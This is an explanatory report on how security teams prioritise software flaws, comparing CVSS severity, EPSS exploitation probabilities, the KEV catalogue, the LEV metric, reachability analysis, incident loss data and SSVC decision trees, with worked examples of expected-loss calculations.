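If a higher severity score always means a larger loss, ranking by severity gives the same order as ranking by expected loss when the probability of a successful attack is the same for every flaw or rises with severity. The orders can match even if the probability falls as severity rises, as long as the loss rises faster. In the four-flaw example, the orders differ because A would cost almost seven times as much as B, but attackers are a hundred times less likely to exploit it. For the severity ranking to match the ranking by value per hour, the repairs must also take similar amounts of time.

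On average, attackers are more likely to exploit flaws with higher severity scores, but the link is weak. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) compared the CVSS severity scores of 6,550 flaws with records of attacks in the year after publication. Their counts imply that attackers exploited 2.7% of the flaws that scored below 7, 5.3% of those from 7 to 8.9, and 8.5% of those at 9 or above. A team that knows only the severity scores should therefore fix the highest-scoring flaws first instead of picking flaws at random.

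But this is only about a threefold difference, whereas the model's predicted probabilities for individual flaws ranged from 0.03% to 92%. A severity score is little help in predicting where a particular flaw falls in that range. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites a study by Tan and colleagues, who found no clear correlation between CVSS scores and EPSS probabilities.

### Why EPSS times CVSS is not an expected loss

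Many teams can look up both a flaw's CVSS score and its EPSS probability, but Jacobs and colleagues advised in 2019 against multiplying them to estimate expected loss, because CVSS scores only rank flaws. CVSS also already includes ease of exploitation, so multiplying it by EPSS partly counts likelihood twice.

The losses from the four flaws differ by a factor of ten, but their CVSS scores only run from 6.5 to 9.8. Multiplying each score by the flaw's yearly probability, used here in place of EPSS, gives 1.5 for B, 0.65 for D, 0.46 for C and 0.02 for A. This ranks D above C, although the expected loss from C is two and a half times as large. The probabilities alone give the same order, so including the severity scores did not change the ranking.

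Other ways of combining the scores can have the opposite problem. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) multiplies CVSS by 1 + EPSS and by a coefficient from SSVC, a decision tree that sorts flaws by how urgently they need action. Since 1 + EPSS is between 1 and 2, even near-certain exploitation can at most double a flaw's score. If the four flaws had the same SSVC coefficient, they would rank A, C, B, D, the same order as by severity. The paper describes its score as a heuristic, not a validated measure of risk.

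Multiplying severity by probability does give an expected loss if the team replaces the CVSS score with a loss in dollars and the worldwide probability with one for its own systems. *CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It multiplies an asset's business value by the fraction that an attack would destroy and by the likelihood of exploitation, then divides by the cost of the patch. This gives the value of a fix in money, but the fraction is derived from severity measures such as CVSS, so a "high" rating still has to be converted into a particular share of the asset's value.

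Jacobs and colleagues suggest that a team without loss figures look at the two scores side by side. The team would fix flaws high on both first, leave those low on both until last, and use its knowledge of its own systems to decide about the rest. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle the choice between A, which is severe and unlikely, and B, which is less severe and much more likely.

### Attackers respond to defences

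Unlike earthquakes, attackers can respond to a defence by looking for whatever it leaves open. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised the use of the formula against terrorism, partly because an intelligent opponent can adapt, so a fixed probability of attack can be badly wrong as soon as the defender acts on it. The National Research Council agreed that the formula was inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, though it found the US government's models of natural hazards close to the state of the art.

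Attackers could cancel out the benefit of fixing B by adapting. Suppose 30% of the attackers who would have succeeded through B switch to C and succeed there. The yearly probability of a successful attack through C then rises by six percentage points, which adds $60,000 of expected loss, the same amount the repair removed. If only 10% do, the repair still reduces expected loss by $40,000 overall.

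An attacker's knowledge can matter as much as the defender's repairs. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine an attacker choosing between two targets. An attack has a 30% chance of success on the first and 60% on the second, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, reducing the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both partially, reducing the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker seems certain to choose the second target, so protecting it heavily looks best.

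But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on the second target would work. It has a 40% chance of failing, in which case the attacker would try the first target instead. Heavy protection of the second target then saves 540,000 lives on average, while partial protection of both saves 576,000. The defender's original probabilities were correct but led to the wrong decision because they didn't include what the attacker could learn.

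Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses such a model, in which an attacker and a defender race to find the same vulnerability. The attacker gives up once the defender's discovery rate *m* multiplied by the repair rate *μ* reaches a threshold *θ*. This threshold is higher if success is worth more to the attacker or searching is more productive, and lower if searching costs more. Below the threshold, the probability of compromise is 1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*), so a defender whose *mμ* is a quarter of *θ* faces a 50% chance of compromise. The model therefore calculates the probability of attack, which the simple formula takes as an input.

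When a defender can't predict how an attacker will respond, Brown and Cox suggest listing the attack probabilities that are consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across them.

For many ordinary attacks, the fixed probability is probably good enough. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that developing an exploit takes a lot of work up front, so attackers put off developing new ones. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, examined records of attacks on more than a million computers. They found that a single flaw accounted for the great majority of attacks on each version of a program, and that attackers replaced an exploit after about two years. One company's repairs are unlikely to change such attackers' plans. An attacker determined to get that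 particular company's secrets is much closer to the opponent Cox describes. The data also predate AI models that can write exploits, which should make it easier for all attackers to switch to new ones.

Ranking by severity has the same weakness. CVSS base scores are public and seldom change, so an attacker who knows that a company fixes only flaws scored 9.0 or above can exploit one scored 8.8.

### Factors that rise and fall together

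Multiplying an average probability by an average loss understates the expected loss if attacks are most likely when they do the most damage. Suppose an online shop's payment page has a 6% chance of a successful attack in December, when a breach would cost $1 million, and a 0.5% chance in each other month, when it would cost $100,000. The expected loss for the year is $65,500, with $60,000 from December and $5,500 from the other months. Multiplying the yearly total of the probabilities, 11.5%, by the average of the monthly losses, $175,000, gives only about $20,000. The shop might then wrongly prioritize a flaw with a steady expected loss of $40,000 a year. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, cite such reversals as a reason to abandon the formula.

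Defining the factors more carefully fixes this particular problem. Impact should be the average loss given that an attack has succeeded, which is about $570,000 for the payment page because more than half of the successful attacks would come in December. Multiplying that by 11.5% gives the correct $65,500. The National Research Council accepts that conditional probabilities can capture such dependence, but not the feedback from an attacker who adapts. It is often easier to calculate the expected loss for each scenario separately and add the results, as with December and the other eleven months.

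Flaws can also be correlated. FIRST gives the example of an organisation with 100 flaws, each with a 5% chance of exploitation. If the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 99.4%. If a single group of attackers would use either all of them or none, the chance is 5%. The average number exploited is five in both cases, so if each flaw causes its own separate loss, the total expected loss is the same. But with correlated flaws, the organisation would usually go a year with none exploited and occasionally have all 100 exploited.

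### Rare catastrophes

A 0.2% chance of losing $2 million and a 40% chance of losing $10,000 have the same expected loss, $4,000, but the $2 million loss could put a small company out of business. Expected loss is an average and doesn't show this difference, so The Open Group also allows analysts to report loss exceedance, the probability that losses will exceed a given amount.

For the four flaws, the chance of losing at least $2 million in a year is 0.2%. All of that chance comes from A, because B, C and D would cost $1.5 million altogether if all three were exploited in the same year. A team that fixes D and B removes $80,000 of expected loss but does not change the chance of losing at least $2 million.

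The answer changes with a less extreme definition of a bad year. One common measure is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. The Open Group publishes a guide to this type of measure, called conditional value at risk. If the flaws are independent and attackers exploit each at most once a year, the average is about $1.49 million before any fixes. Fixing A lowers it to $1.32 million, while fixing D and B lowers it to $1.21 million. Even a fairly cautious company should choose D and B, unless a loss of around $2 million would put it out of business.

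A company that couldn't survive such a loss can decide what chance of ruin it will accept, make the repairs needed to stay within that limit, and rank the rest by value per hour. It might then start with A. Ranking by severity would also put A first, but A would score 9.8 whether the loss were $2 million or $2,000. If the company has only the 40 hours, choosing A means giving up the $80,000 reduction in expected loss from fixing D and B to remove a 0.2% chance of ruin. This makes sense only if the owners consider ruin at least as bad as losing $40 million.

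## How the probability of exploitation is predicted

To calculate an expected loss, a defender needs a probability of attack, and the usual public source is EPSS. Every day, it estimates the probability that sensors somewhere in the world will record an attempt to exploit each published CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes the scores for free, and 111 security products were using them by January 2025.

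### How EPSS works

EPSS is a statistical model that its builders fit to information about flaws and records of past attacks. The information about a flaw includes which product it is in, what type of weakness it is, whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether exploit code is public and how much people are discussing it. An algorithm calculates how much each of these factors should count, based on which flaws attackers went on to use, whereas experts chose the weights in CVSS.

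The attack records come from companies that run sensors. These include intrusion detection systems, which compare network traffic with the signatures of known attacks, and honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract attackers. The sensors record attempts, whether or not they succeed. According to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, attacks on a flaw are often sporadic, so the model's builders record when each one happened and when each piece of information about the flaw became public.

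These dates let them test the model on events it has not seen. They train it on 12 months of data ending two months ago, then compare its predictions with the attacks of the last two months.

The algorithm, XGBoost, builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it. This lets the same information count more in some contexts than in others. For example, public exploit code might matter a great deal for a flaw in an internet-facing server and hardly at all for one that requires physical access. The builders also tried neural networks, which to their surprise did no better.

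The model does not use recent attacks on a flaw to score it. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. Sensor companies sell this information, and a jump in a public score would reveal it. Sensors also miss attacks. When the builders tried including recent attacks, the model gave very low scores to flaws that had none on record, although some of those flaws were probably being attacked undetected. FIRST therefore recommends EPSS only for flaws with no evidence of current attacks. Such evidence should override the score.

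Empirical Security, the company that now builds EPSS, also has its own model that does use recent attacks. The model has 2,823 inputs, which the company often refreshes hourly.

### Calibration, percentiles and thresholds

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often attacks are attempted, so attackers should try about one in ten of the flaws it scores at 10% within the 30 days. A badly calibrated model can rank flaws correctly by likelihood but wrongly by expected loss. Suppose a model gives one flaw 2% and another 10%, when the true figures are 1% and 20%. If a successful attack would cost $1 million through the first and $150,000 through the second, multiplying by the model's figures gives $20,000 and $15,000. The true figures give $10,000 and $30,000, so the second flaw should come first.

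FIRST also publishes a percentile for each flaw, which is the share of scored flaws with the same or a lower probability. Because most probabilities are very low, a modest one can have a high percentile. The software company Minimus cites figures from an earlier version of EPSS in which a flaw with a 25% probability was in the 95th percentile. Anyone who mistook that percentile for a probability would overstate the expected loss almost fourfold. Romanosky and Jacobs, in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, call the probability the "most direct output" of the model.

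Many teams choose a threshold and fix every flaw that scores above it. FIRST has never recommended one, because the right threshold depends on how many repairs a team can make and how much risk it will accept. Teams also need to check their thresholds whenever the model changes. On 15 June 2026, the day version 5 replaced version 4, one flaw's score rose from 0.04% to 0.71%, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*. Another flaw's score fell from 0.52% to 0.23% the same day, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2025-5813*. A team with a threshold of 0.5% would have added the first flaw to its repair list and dropped the second, even if nothing about either flaw had changed.

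### From 16 variables to version 5

The first version of EPSS used 16 variables, few enough for a spreadsheet. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), it used logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, to predict attacks in the first year after a flaw's publication. Daily scores began in 2021.

In 2022, version 2 switched to machine learning with more than 1,000 variables and to the 30-day window. Version 3 followed in March 2023 with about 1,500 variables. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, its accuracy fell slightly over the next two years. Version 4 added malware and detections on individual computers to the attack records, which then covered about 12,000 flaws a month.

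EPSS version 5 has been in use since 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. It is better at recognising published exploit code, and its builders also worked on calibration. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on data from 4 May, 23% higher than version 4's 0.514. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1.

The announcement doesn't name this measure, but the description fits average precision. It is calculated by going down the model's ranking, stopping at each flaw that attackers used, and working out what share of the flaws so far were ones that attackers used. These shares are then averaged. If attackers use two flaws out of ten and the model ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1 out of 1 and 2 out of 4, so the average is 0.75. The 0.633 means that flaws attackers used were much closer to the top of the list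 than they would be by chance, not that 63% of the predictions were right.

Empirical Security has an interest in a good result because it builds the model, and its *EPSS Model* advertises hourly updates, business support and access to old versions. The announcement gives results for only one date, and some of the gain may come from training on newer data. The measure depends only on the order of the flaws, so it doesn't show whether calibration improved.

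### The list of known exploited flaws

KEV, CISA's catalogue, lists flaws that attackers have already used or tried to use. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for adding a flaw:

- It has a CVE.
- There is reliable evidence that someone has run malicious code to exploit it on a system without the owner's permission.
- There is something clear that defenders can do about it, such as installing an update.

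Failed attempts count, including attacks on honeypots. Scanning for vulnerable systems doesn't count, nor does publishing code that shows how an attack would work.

The KEV catalogue had 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. EPSS sensors recorded exploitation attempts on several times as many flaws in a single month. The counts differ partly because KEV covers only products relevant to the US government or critical infrastructure, while EPSS includes automated attempts that may never find a vulnerable target. A flaw's absence from KEV is therefore weak evidence that attackers haven't tried to exploit it.

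A KEV listing is also evidence only of past exploitation, and entries usually stay in the catalogue permanently. EPSS uses KEV listings as one input and learns from past data what tends to happen after a listing. Attacks might increase because of the publicity, or decrease because defenders hurry to fix the flaw. Until June 2026, a KEV listing was enough to give federal agencies a deadline to fix the flaw, usually two weeks. The directive that replaced this rule uses KEV status as one of four criteria.

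### Estimating which flaws attackers have already used

Because KEV is incomplete, *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, NIST, May 2025) proposed a metric called LEV to estimate the chance that a flaw has already been exploited. LEV combines all of the flaw's past EPSS scores.

The method divides the time since the flaw's first EPSS score into 30-day windows and takes the score from the first day of each. If these scores are *p₁*, *p₂* and so on up to *pₙ*, then:

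LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − *p₁*) × (1 − *p₂*) × … × (1 − *pₙ*)

Each bracket is the chance of no recorded exploitation in one window. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance of none in any window, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one. With scores of 10%, 20% and 10% for three windows, LEV is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 35%. If the last window is incomplete, its score is reduced in proportion to the time covered.

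Low EPSS scores can add up to a high LEV. Mell and Spring give the example of CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in an add-on for WordPress websites. Over 20 windows its EPSS score was never above 16%, but its LEV reached 70%.

The formula assumes that a flaw's current EPSS score is the right probability for the next window if nobody has exploited the flaw so far. If somebody has, Mell and Spring expect the true probability to be higher, since attackers tend to keep using an exploit that works. They therefore treat LEV as a lower bound, but warn that it could be wrong if it treats related scores as independent.

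This is a serious problem, because EPSS doesn't use the sensors' records of attacks on a flaw to score that flaw. Suppose the model gives 100 similar flaws, none of them in KEV, a score of 5% each. Attackers use the same five every month and never touch the other 95. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since attackers use 5% of the flaws in each window. But after 20 windows, LEV would be 64% for every flaw, which implies that attackers had used about 64 of them instead of five. Real attackers are less consistent, but the more they return to the same flaws, the more LEV overstates how many they have used, so it isn't a reliable lower bound.

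Converting an EPSS score to a yearly probability presents the same difficulty. A steady score of 2% gives about 22% over twelve windows if the windows are independent, but the yearly figure could be barely above 2% if attackers keep using the same few flaws.

LEV's margin of error is unknown because Mell and Spring had no public record of attacks to test it against. Even a list of every flaw with an LEV above 10% included fewer than 60% of KEV's entries, so they advise against using LEV in place of KEV. LEV may be more useful for suggesting additions to KEV lists, since several hundred flaws had an LEV of almost 100% and many of these were missing from the lists they examined.

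Mell and Spring also propose a composite score, which is the highest of a flaw's EPSS score, its LEV and its KEV status, which counts as 100% if the flaw is listed. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to LEV* objects that this confuses past exploitation with future exploitation. Mell and Spring wanted to make sure that teams fix flaws with a history of attacks, and the composite is a reasonable way to do that. But it would distort an estimate of expected loss. If a flaw in KEV had a 4% chance of attack in the next month, counting it as 100% would make the estimate 25 times too high.

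### What an EPSS score leaves out

An EPSS score estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw, whether or not they succeed. An attempt counts even if the target fixed the flaw years ago, so a flaw in software that attackers probe constantly can have a high score even if few of the attempts work.

An EPSS score estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw anywhere, not the chance that they will target a particular organisation. Suppose 100,000 companies use a program and attackers try a flaw in it at 500 of them each month. The correct EPSS score is close to 100%, but a company chosen at random has only a 0.5% chance of being targeted that month.

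EPSS does not score flaws without a CVE. This excludes most jailbreaks, bugs in software that a company wrote for its own use, and configuration mistakes. It also makes EPSS of little use to a software maker deciding which unpublished flaws to fix first.

### The CERT/CC critique and the maintainers' answer

Jonathan Spring, who later co-designed LEV, belonged to FIRST's special interest group on EPSS. In a post for CERT/CC (2022), he objected that the group had no formal oversight of the model's development and that most members couldn't see the data or the code. The data came from a few companies, which could stop donating it at any time.

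Spring also argued that "exploited in the wild" was a misleading description of what EPSS predicted. As far as Spring could tell, the phrase meant that an intrusion detection signature had matched traffic on the network of a customer of AlienVault or Fortinet, two security companies. Only about 10% of CVEs had a signature, so the sensors could not have detected attacks on the rest. Spring guessed that the customers were mostly ordinary, midsize businesses in North America. EPSS gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices. Spring advised against relying on it to protect industrial equipment in factories or hospitals.

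FIRST says that its agreements with commercial partners prevent it from sharing the data, and that accurate free scores matter more to it than transparency. It cites the tests on later attacks as evidence that the scores are accurate. It also says that a score may look wrong for a particular flaw because the model works from averages over many similar flaws. It argues that users should compare EPSS with the alternatives rather than with perfection.

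This answer works well for organisations like those that host the sensors. It is much weaker for a hospital or factory, because testing the model on later records from the same sensors can't reveal attacks that those sensors never detect. These attacks are also missing from the training data, so the model learns to give low scores to the flaws they exploit. The detections added in version 4 should have reduced this problem, but outsiders can't check by how much without the data. Spring's advice to compare the scores with an organisation's own experience still makes sense.

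CERT/CC has since become more favourable to EPSS. Its *EPSS → SSVC Intro* says that EPSS "can be a valuable input" and shows how to use it in the SSVC decision tree.

### When exploits appear within hours

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommended fixing every flaw in KEV immediately, then every flaw above a chosen EPSS threshold. Most organisations don't manage even the first step. According to a Verizon report cited by the security company Tenable, organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

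The second step is easy to follow, but it ranks flaws by probability alone. With a threshold of 10%, a team would fix a flaw that scored 11% on an unimportant test server before one that scored 9% on the payroll system.

The rule may also be too slow for new flaws. Anthropic warns in the same guide that exploits can appear within hours of a patch, because AI models are good at working backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. The public EPSS scores change only once a day, and attacks on a flaw don't raise its score directly. The score rises only when other information changes, such as when someone publishes exploit code.

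New flaws also tend to start with very low scores. Mell and Spring describe two flaws whose scores began at zero, rose, peaked and then declined, a pattern they call very typical. The WordPress flaw's score stayed near zero for its first three windows. If attackers start using a flaw on the day it becomes public, its score could easily be below a team's threshold. FIRST's advice to let evidence of attacks override the score helps only once somebody has noticed and reported the attacks.

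How often this happens depends on how quickly attackers move, and the figures for that vary widely. An older study cited in CISA's *BOD 22-01* found that attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 is much longer, at 80 days, though shorter than its figure for 2025. The two sources probably differ mainly because they cover different sets of exploited flaws, so the gap doesn't show that attackers have become slower since the older study.

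Recent additions to KEV also suggest that attackers are moving faster. CISA added 324 flaws between January and 27 November 2026, 45% more than in the same period of 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Of these, 71% had CVE numbers from 2026. Flaws with CVE numbers from 2023 or earlier fell from 22% of additions in 2025 to 13% in 2026. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because those flaws were a year older and the number of new CVEs more than doubled. The counts don't allow a comparison of flaws that were the same age when listed.

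The delay matters much less for the backlog of older flaws, because the information EPSS uses has had time to accumulate. Mell and Spring cite an estimate that 66% of exploits target flaws at least five years old. For new flaws in internet-facing applications, Anthropic has a separate rule, which is to install the patch within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, regardless of the EPSS score. A team that follows this rule still has to find out quickly that an exploit exists. If it can't, it is safer to patch the most exposed and valuable systems first, without waiting for the score to rise.

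## How exposure and loss are estimated

To turn a worldwide EPSS score into an expected loss for one organisation, a defender needs to know whether the organisation runs the vulnerable component, whether outsiders can reach it, whether the vulnerable code ever runs, whether other controls would stop an attack, and what a successful attack would cost. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* says most teams get stuck on this local context. The company sells models that supply it, but the context can change the estimate greatly whether or not a defender uses such a product.

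### From a worldwide probability to a local one

Attackers use most exploited flaws against very few organisations. *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a 2024 report by the research firm Cyentia Institute with FIRST, found that attacks on half of the exploited CVEs were never detected at more than 0.02% of organisations. Fewer than 5% of the CVEs were attacked at more than one organisation in ten. The data came from over 100,000 organisations, according to Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits*, so 0.02% is about 20 of them. Like EPSS scores, these figures include failed attempts.

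For example, a company might run a file-sharing program with a flaw that EPSS scores at 40%. The other figures in this table are invented, except Cyentia's 0.02%.

| What the company takes into account | Adjustment | Chance over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Someone, somewhere, tries to exploit the flaw (EPSS) | | 40% |
| Attackers try it at 0.02% of organisations | × 0.0002 | 0.008% |
| The company runs the program, as 1 organisation in 50 does | × 50 | 0.4% |
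| Outsiders can reach its copy, as they can half of all copies | × 2 | 0.8% |
| There is a 50% chance that the vulnerable code runs in its setup | × 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Its firewall stops three attempts in four | × 0.25 | 0.1% |

The result is 400 times lower than the EPSS score. Two of the steps raise the probability because the table assumes that attackers try only organisations with a copy they can reach. This concentrates all the attempts on 1% of organisations, including this company. If attackers instead picked organisations at random, those two steps would not apply and the result would be 0.001%. So the estimate can be wrong by a factor of 100 even if the company knows its own systems perfectly.

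The 0.02% figure is also rough. It is the upper limit for the less widespread half of exploited flaws, and a flaw with a 40% EPSS score may well belong to the more widespread half. If attackers tried a flaw at a tenth of all organisations, the starting figure in the second row would be 500 times higher.

The firewall figure is usually a guess. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes asking experts how well each control works and pooling their answers. The method starts by treating every effectiveness from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. A team that used this starting point without revising it would halve the probability because of a control nobody had tested. Controls can also stop working. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* points out that a firewall rule protects a system only until someone changes the rule.

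### When reachability analysis misleads

Programs contain so much code from outside libraries that it is hard to establish by hand whether the vulnerable code ever runs. A basic scanner compares the version of each library with a list of CVEs and raises an alert for every match. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 92% of such alerts were false alarms. Checking whether the program used the vulnerable functions removed 61.9% of the false alarms. Out of 100 alerts, that would leave about 35 false ones and 8 real ones, assuming the check discarded no real ones.

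Many tools make this check without running the program. They build a call graph, a map of which functions call which, and search it for a path from the program's starting points to the vulnerable function. *CAPE* (2026), a tool for prioritising flaws, classifies a component as not exploitable if the search finds no path.

That inference is risky because call graphs have gaps. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested it on two Python programs by running them and recording which functions executed. In asciinema, the call graph showed no path to 123 functions, but 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 such functions ran. Python can call a function without naming it in the code, for example when the program stores the function in a variable and calls it later, and many of these calls were missing from the graphs. Adding four missing links to the asciinema graph would have made 50 of the 113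 functions reachable.

The tool had also marked five security findings in asciinema as unreachable, but all five were in functions that ran. The researchers tried a rule that changes doubtful "unreachable" verdicts to "unknown". It caught 62 of the 113 errors but none of those five.

Results should be better for other programs, since the researchers chose these two partly because the call graph disagreed with one drawn by hand. The earlier results they cite vary widely. Eclipse Steady combines code analysis with test runs, and in two evaluations, 7.9% and 11.7% of the cases with reachable vulnerable code were found only by combining the two methods. In an evaluation on JavaScript packages, the reported false-negative rate was 48%.

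An "unreachable" verdict should therefore reduce a flaw's exposure without setting it to zero. Flaw B in the earlier four-flaw example had an expected loss of $60,000 a year. If one "unreachable" verdict in ten is wrong, a flaw like B still has an expected loss of $6,000 after such a verdict, which is more than the $4,000 for flaw A.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an attacker can exploit any code the program can reach. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) counts a flaw as exploitable only if the attacker controls a path from the program's public side to the vulnerable code and the program is in a state that triggers the flaw. The database program MongoDB 8.2.6 includes a vulnerable version of Brotli, a compression library, and its code can call Brotli. But the default settings don't use Brotli for network messages, so an attacker can't reach the vulnerable code. Installations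 with a different setting need a separate check.

AI agents can read code and settings together, but they don't yet do this reliably. Barsch and colleagues gave eight models 54 cases, a third of which involved libraries with no known flaw. Working alone, the models scored between 56% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 67% (Qwen 3.8) on balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of case equal weight. They often hedged or reported flaws that didn't exist. Qwen 3.8 reached 82% when a panel of four other agents checked its claims against a record of what it had done. At that accuracy, an agent can help decide which alerts a person should look at first, but it shouldn't close alerts itself.

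### What incidents cost

Two large collections of loss data describe a typical incident very differently. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses public records such as company filings and lawsuits. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses US insurance claims.

| | Cyentia, 2015–2024 | Verizon, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $603,000 | $83,000 |
| Large losses | 5% exceed $32 million | 10% exceed $920,000 and 2.5% exceed $5 million |
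| Mean loss | $14 million | At least $1 million (exact figure unpublished) |

Small incidents seldom appear in public records, which probably explains much of the difference. Verizon's data understate the largest losses because insurance policies limit payouts, and they leave out the smallest incidents because those fall below the deductible. Both collections mostly omit damage to reputation. The choice between them matters even more for recent incidents. For 2024, Cyentia puts the median loss at $2.9 million and Verizon at about $110,000.

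The mean is far above the median because a few enormous losses pull it up. If nine incidents cost $100,000 each and a tenth costs $10 million, the median is $100,000 and the mean is $1.09 million. Security losses often follow roughly this pattern at every scale, so that their logarithms form something like a bell curve. For an exact bell curve:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the losses. Cyentia's median and 95th percentile imply a σ of about 2.4, which would make the mean about 18 times the median, or $11 million. The actual mean is higher, at $14 million.

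Expected loss requires the mean, because a defender's long-run losses include rare disasters. Using Cyentia's median instead would understate the loss by a factor of 23. But the overall mean is far too high for a small firm. For companies with revenue below $100 million, Cyentia gives a median of $357,000 and a 95th percentile of $9.1 million, and the same formula then gives a mean of about $2.5 million. Even that is probably too high for the dental practice, since the median among Verizon's claimants with revenue below $25 million was $38,000. IBM's widely quoted average is also a mean, and few small companies should expect a loss near it. It was $4.99 million for 2026, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

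These figures help estimate the scale of a loss but do little to rank flaws. A company that used the same average loss for every flaw would be ranking by probability and exposure alone. It needs to consider what an attacker could do from each system. In Cyentia's data for 2024, the median loss was $3.2 million for ransomware and $6,900 for accidental disclosures and insider misuse. Verizon found that business interruption appeared in about 10% of claims but made up 22% of the known costs. A flaw that could halt production should therefore be assigned a much higher loss than one that exposes an old mailing list.

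### Why CVSS impact ratings can't replace a loss figure

The CVSS impact sub-score can't replace a loss estimate because, like the overall score, it covers too narrow a range. In v3.1 it runs only from about 1.4 to 5.9 for flaws that have any impact and don't change scope, whereas Cyentia's 95th percentile loss is 53 times its median.

The base ratings also cover effects on data and software but ignore what the system is for. A flaw that gives complete control of an infusion pump can get the same impact rating as one that gives complete control of a label printer. CISA's *SSVC Calculator* includes a scale for harm to people and society. Its highest level covers flaws that could cause multiple deaths, serious environmental damage or the collapse of a financial grid. Some of these harms are hard to value in dollars, and a defender may prefer not to do so.

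### Sorting flaws with a decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) avoids multiplication altogether. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, proposed it as a way around some of the problems with CVSS. An assessor answers a few multiple-choice questions, and a decision tree turns each combination of answers into an action. Software makers and their customers use different trees because they have different decisions to make. CERT/CC's tree for an organisation deciding when to install a patch has four questions, which it calls decision points:

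| Decision point | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | None known; public exploit code or a well-known method; active attacks |
| System exposure | Small (local or tightly controlled); controlled (some restrictions); open (such as a public website) |
| Automatable | Whether an attacker can reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them: no or yes |
| Human impact | Low, medium, high or very high, based on danger to people and damage to the organisation's essential work |

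The tree has four outcomes. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means waiting for regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. "Immediate" means putting everyone on the repair and, if need be, stopping normal operations.

The dental practice's technician could apply this tree to the booking flaw. The website is open to the internet, and an attacker could automate the search for vulnerable practices. If exploit code is public but nobody has reported an attack, the outcome is "scheduled", whether the technician rates the human impact of leaked patient records as low or medium. If reports of attacks then appear, the outcome changes to "out-of-cycle" for either rating. The printer flaw has no public exploit, sits on a restricted network, is hard to attack automatically and has a low human impact, so the outcome is "defer",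 even though CVSS rates it critical.

CISA (2022) published its own tree with different questions, which cover exploitation, technical impact, automation, how much essential work depends on the system, and harm to the public. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the tree's four outcomes. "Track" and "Track*" both mean fixing the flaw on the normal timetable, with closer monitoring for "Track*". "Attend" means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

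That tree has no question about exposure, but CISA's June 2026 directive for federal agencies does. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers. Taking a system off the public internet relaxes the requirement for six of the eight combinations of the other answers. For a flaw outside KEV that attackers can automate and that gives them total control, it extends the deadline from 3 days to 60. If the same kind of flaw is in KEV, the deadline doesn't change.

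### What categories gain and lose

Categories work best when a defender has facts but no reliable probabilities. It may be impossible to know whether a flaw has a 1% or a 10% chance of being exploited this year, but a defender can check whether exploit code is public. Small disagreements often don't matter, as with the booking flaw. The tree can also give a threat to life its own category without putting a monetary value on it, and an organisation can debate the rules before a crisis.

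Someone still has to supply the SSVC values. When CISA issued the directive, it had supplied them for only 45.8% of CVEs, according to Garrity in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing values.

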